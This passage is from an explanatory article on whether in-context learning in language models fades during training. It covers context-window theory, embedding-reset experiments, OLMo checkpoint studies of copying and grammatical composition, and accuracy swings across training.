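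They also compared released versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3. The versions with longer context windows scored significantly lower in 20 of 23 comparisons. But those versions had also received additional training, so the window wasn't the only difference.

### What a longer window makes possible

Suppose a text names Budapest as the capital of Hungary in its first paragraph and again in its fifth. To predict the second mention, a model has to rely on its weights for the fact only if the first mention is outside its context window. Otherwise, it can copy the name from the earlier text.

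Uzunoglu and colleagues turn this idea into a short proof. Let $I_n(\delta)$ be the smallest amount of information about the source of the data that the weights must contain for a model with a window of $n$ tokens to keep its average error at or below $\delta$. Then

$$I_m(\delta) \le I_n(\delta) \quad \text{whenever } m > n$$

A model with a longer context window can ignore the extra tokens and use the same weights to do exactly what a model with a shorter window does. It therefore never needs more stored information, and it may need less.

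The proof concerns only the minimum information that a model's weights must contain. A longer window can lower this minimum, but doesn't always. Even when it does, the trained model may not reach the minimum, because gradient descent doesn't minimize the information in the weights, and a model may store a fact that it could also have looked up. Experiments are needed to show whether models trained with longer windows store less knowledge in their weights.

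### Tokens the model has never seen

One kind of ICL does fade in models trained on real text. A language model stores what it has learned about each token in its vocabulary as a vector called an embedding. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand and colleagues replaced the embeddings of some words with random vectors, so the model could infer those words' roles only from the rest of the sentence. They call success on this test structural in-context learning.

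The researchers examined checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, a set of models that learn to fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a word was a noun or an adjective, and tested it on sentences of the form "The dog is happy". When the noun and adjective both had random embeddings, the classifier's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. Structural in-context learning (ICL) also faded in Pythia-1.4B.

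As training went on, the MultiBERTs relied less on the rest of the sentence to represent familiar words. In "The happy is dog", the position of "happy" suggests a noun, but later checkpoints increasingly represented it as the adjective it usually is. The advantage of using context shrank faster for common words than for rare ones, probably because training updates the embeddings of common words far more often.

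In a small model trained on an artificial version of the task, resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps prevented the loss of structural ICL, but weight decay didn't. This "active forgetting" forces the rest of the network to work with embeddings that contain no information yet, but it also keeps the model from storing anything lasting about individual words. So Anand and colleagues tried stopping the resets partway through training. The small models then used their weights for common words and the context for rare and new ones.

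The researchers adapted the method to an existing language model, GPT-2 Large. At each fine-tuning step, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original embeddings after the step. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at completing logical arguments that contained an unknown term, whereas ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped. They left open whether temporary forgetting would work in large-scale pretraining.

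This loss may matter little in everyday use, because a language model's tokenizer usually splits an invented word such as "Gigamuru" into several familiar pieces, each with a trained embedding. The exceptions are tokens in the vocabulary that hardly ever occurred in training, which some otherwise capable models can't repeat when asked.

### Checkpoints across trillions of tokens

Simple copying from the context appears early and stays. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. When a label was repeated in the prompt, both models ranked it first at every checkpoint, from the earliest (21 billion tokens for one model and 42 billion for the other) to the last, at about 4 trillion. When each label appeared only once, finding the right one was harder. The larger model could do this by 630 billion tokens and was still almost as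 good at 3.9 trillion, while the smaller one never learned to do it.

Combining several pieces of information takes longer still. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, invented a small grammar for each prompt. In one, "big" adds "-or" to a made-up word, "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example will produce "wug-or-um".

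The researchers blocked OLMo-2-7B's attention to parts of the prompt to find out which words influenced its answer. Early in training, the ending in the closest example had the most influence. The word "many" overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model did no better than chance at picking the right form from four options until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it didn't start writing the form unaided until around 3.6 trillion. This is the opposite of transience, because a demanding kind of ICL was still developing near the end of a long training run.

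Progress is not always steady. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo-2-13B briefly went back to relying on the closest example. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings in OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model. One of its prompts contained addition and subtraction problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern outputs 4. OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights got 81% of such problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

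The models swung in a similar way when the examples in a prompt had reversed labels, such as "negative" for a favorable film review. At some checkpoints they followed the reversed labels, and at others they returned to the usual ones. Their accuracy with correct labels was stable throughout. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which kind dominates. Because the data was in random order, this explanation requires small chance differences between batches to be enough to shift the result.

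These swings make transience hard to measure in language models. A researcher who compared only the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens would conclude that the model had lost the ability completely. They would need to test many consecutive checkpoints to show a lasting decline.

In at least one related case, effects of data in small models can carry over to large ones. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two countries is larger, a task that tests stored facts rather than in-context learning. Models with 163 million weights first chose the country that training texts mentioned more often, then chose by position in the question, and finally learned to compare the areas. When they made all countries about equally common in the data, the first phase was weaker and the models learned the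 task sooner. The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, although not every model went through all three on every task.

### Why in-context learning has lasted

In the long Omniglot runs, the network could have answered every training question from its weights. Ordinary text, however, includes names of characters in novels and variables in computer programs that may appear nowhere else, so a model can predict their later mentions only from the context. This long tail of rare items keeps a lookup circuit useful however long training lasts. This explanation has the most direct support, since skewed data prevented much of the loss in the biography experiments.

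Ordinary training text also rarely repeats exactly. Developers usually remove duplicate documents and train on most of the remaining text only a few times, whereas each Omniglot character was the query about a million times in the longest runs. Memorizing should therefore take longer. Within a single document, however, a name usually recurs as exactly the same tokens, similar to the experiment where an identical image in the context stopped ICL from fading. Slower memorization and lasting ICL are both plausible in language models, but the checkpoint studies used finished training runs, so they couldn't vary either kind of repetition.

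Weight decay is a weaker explanation, because in small networks it can either preserve in-context learning or speed up its loss. Kim and colleagues suspect that it gradually weakens lookup circuits that the model rarely uses, but they didn't vary the amount of weight decay to test this.

Training may also end before ICL starts to fade. OLMo-2-7B was still improving at the grammar task near the end of its run. The Chinchilla rule estimates how much text a model of a given size should train on to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. The models that Wen and colleagues studied had trained on 9 to 90 times that much, and their ordinary in-context performance hadn't declined. A much longer run could still produce a decline. Researchers can't use the formula for the time to transience to predict when, because it requires the best possible memorizing predictor, which they can calculate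 for a set of urns but not for the web.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task is a more immediate threat to in-context learning (ICL) than long pretraining. Malu and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on translation without examples in the prompt became worse at using a closely related example when given one. Such training lacks the variety of ordinary text and has no examples to look up, so it does little to maintain the ability.
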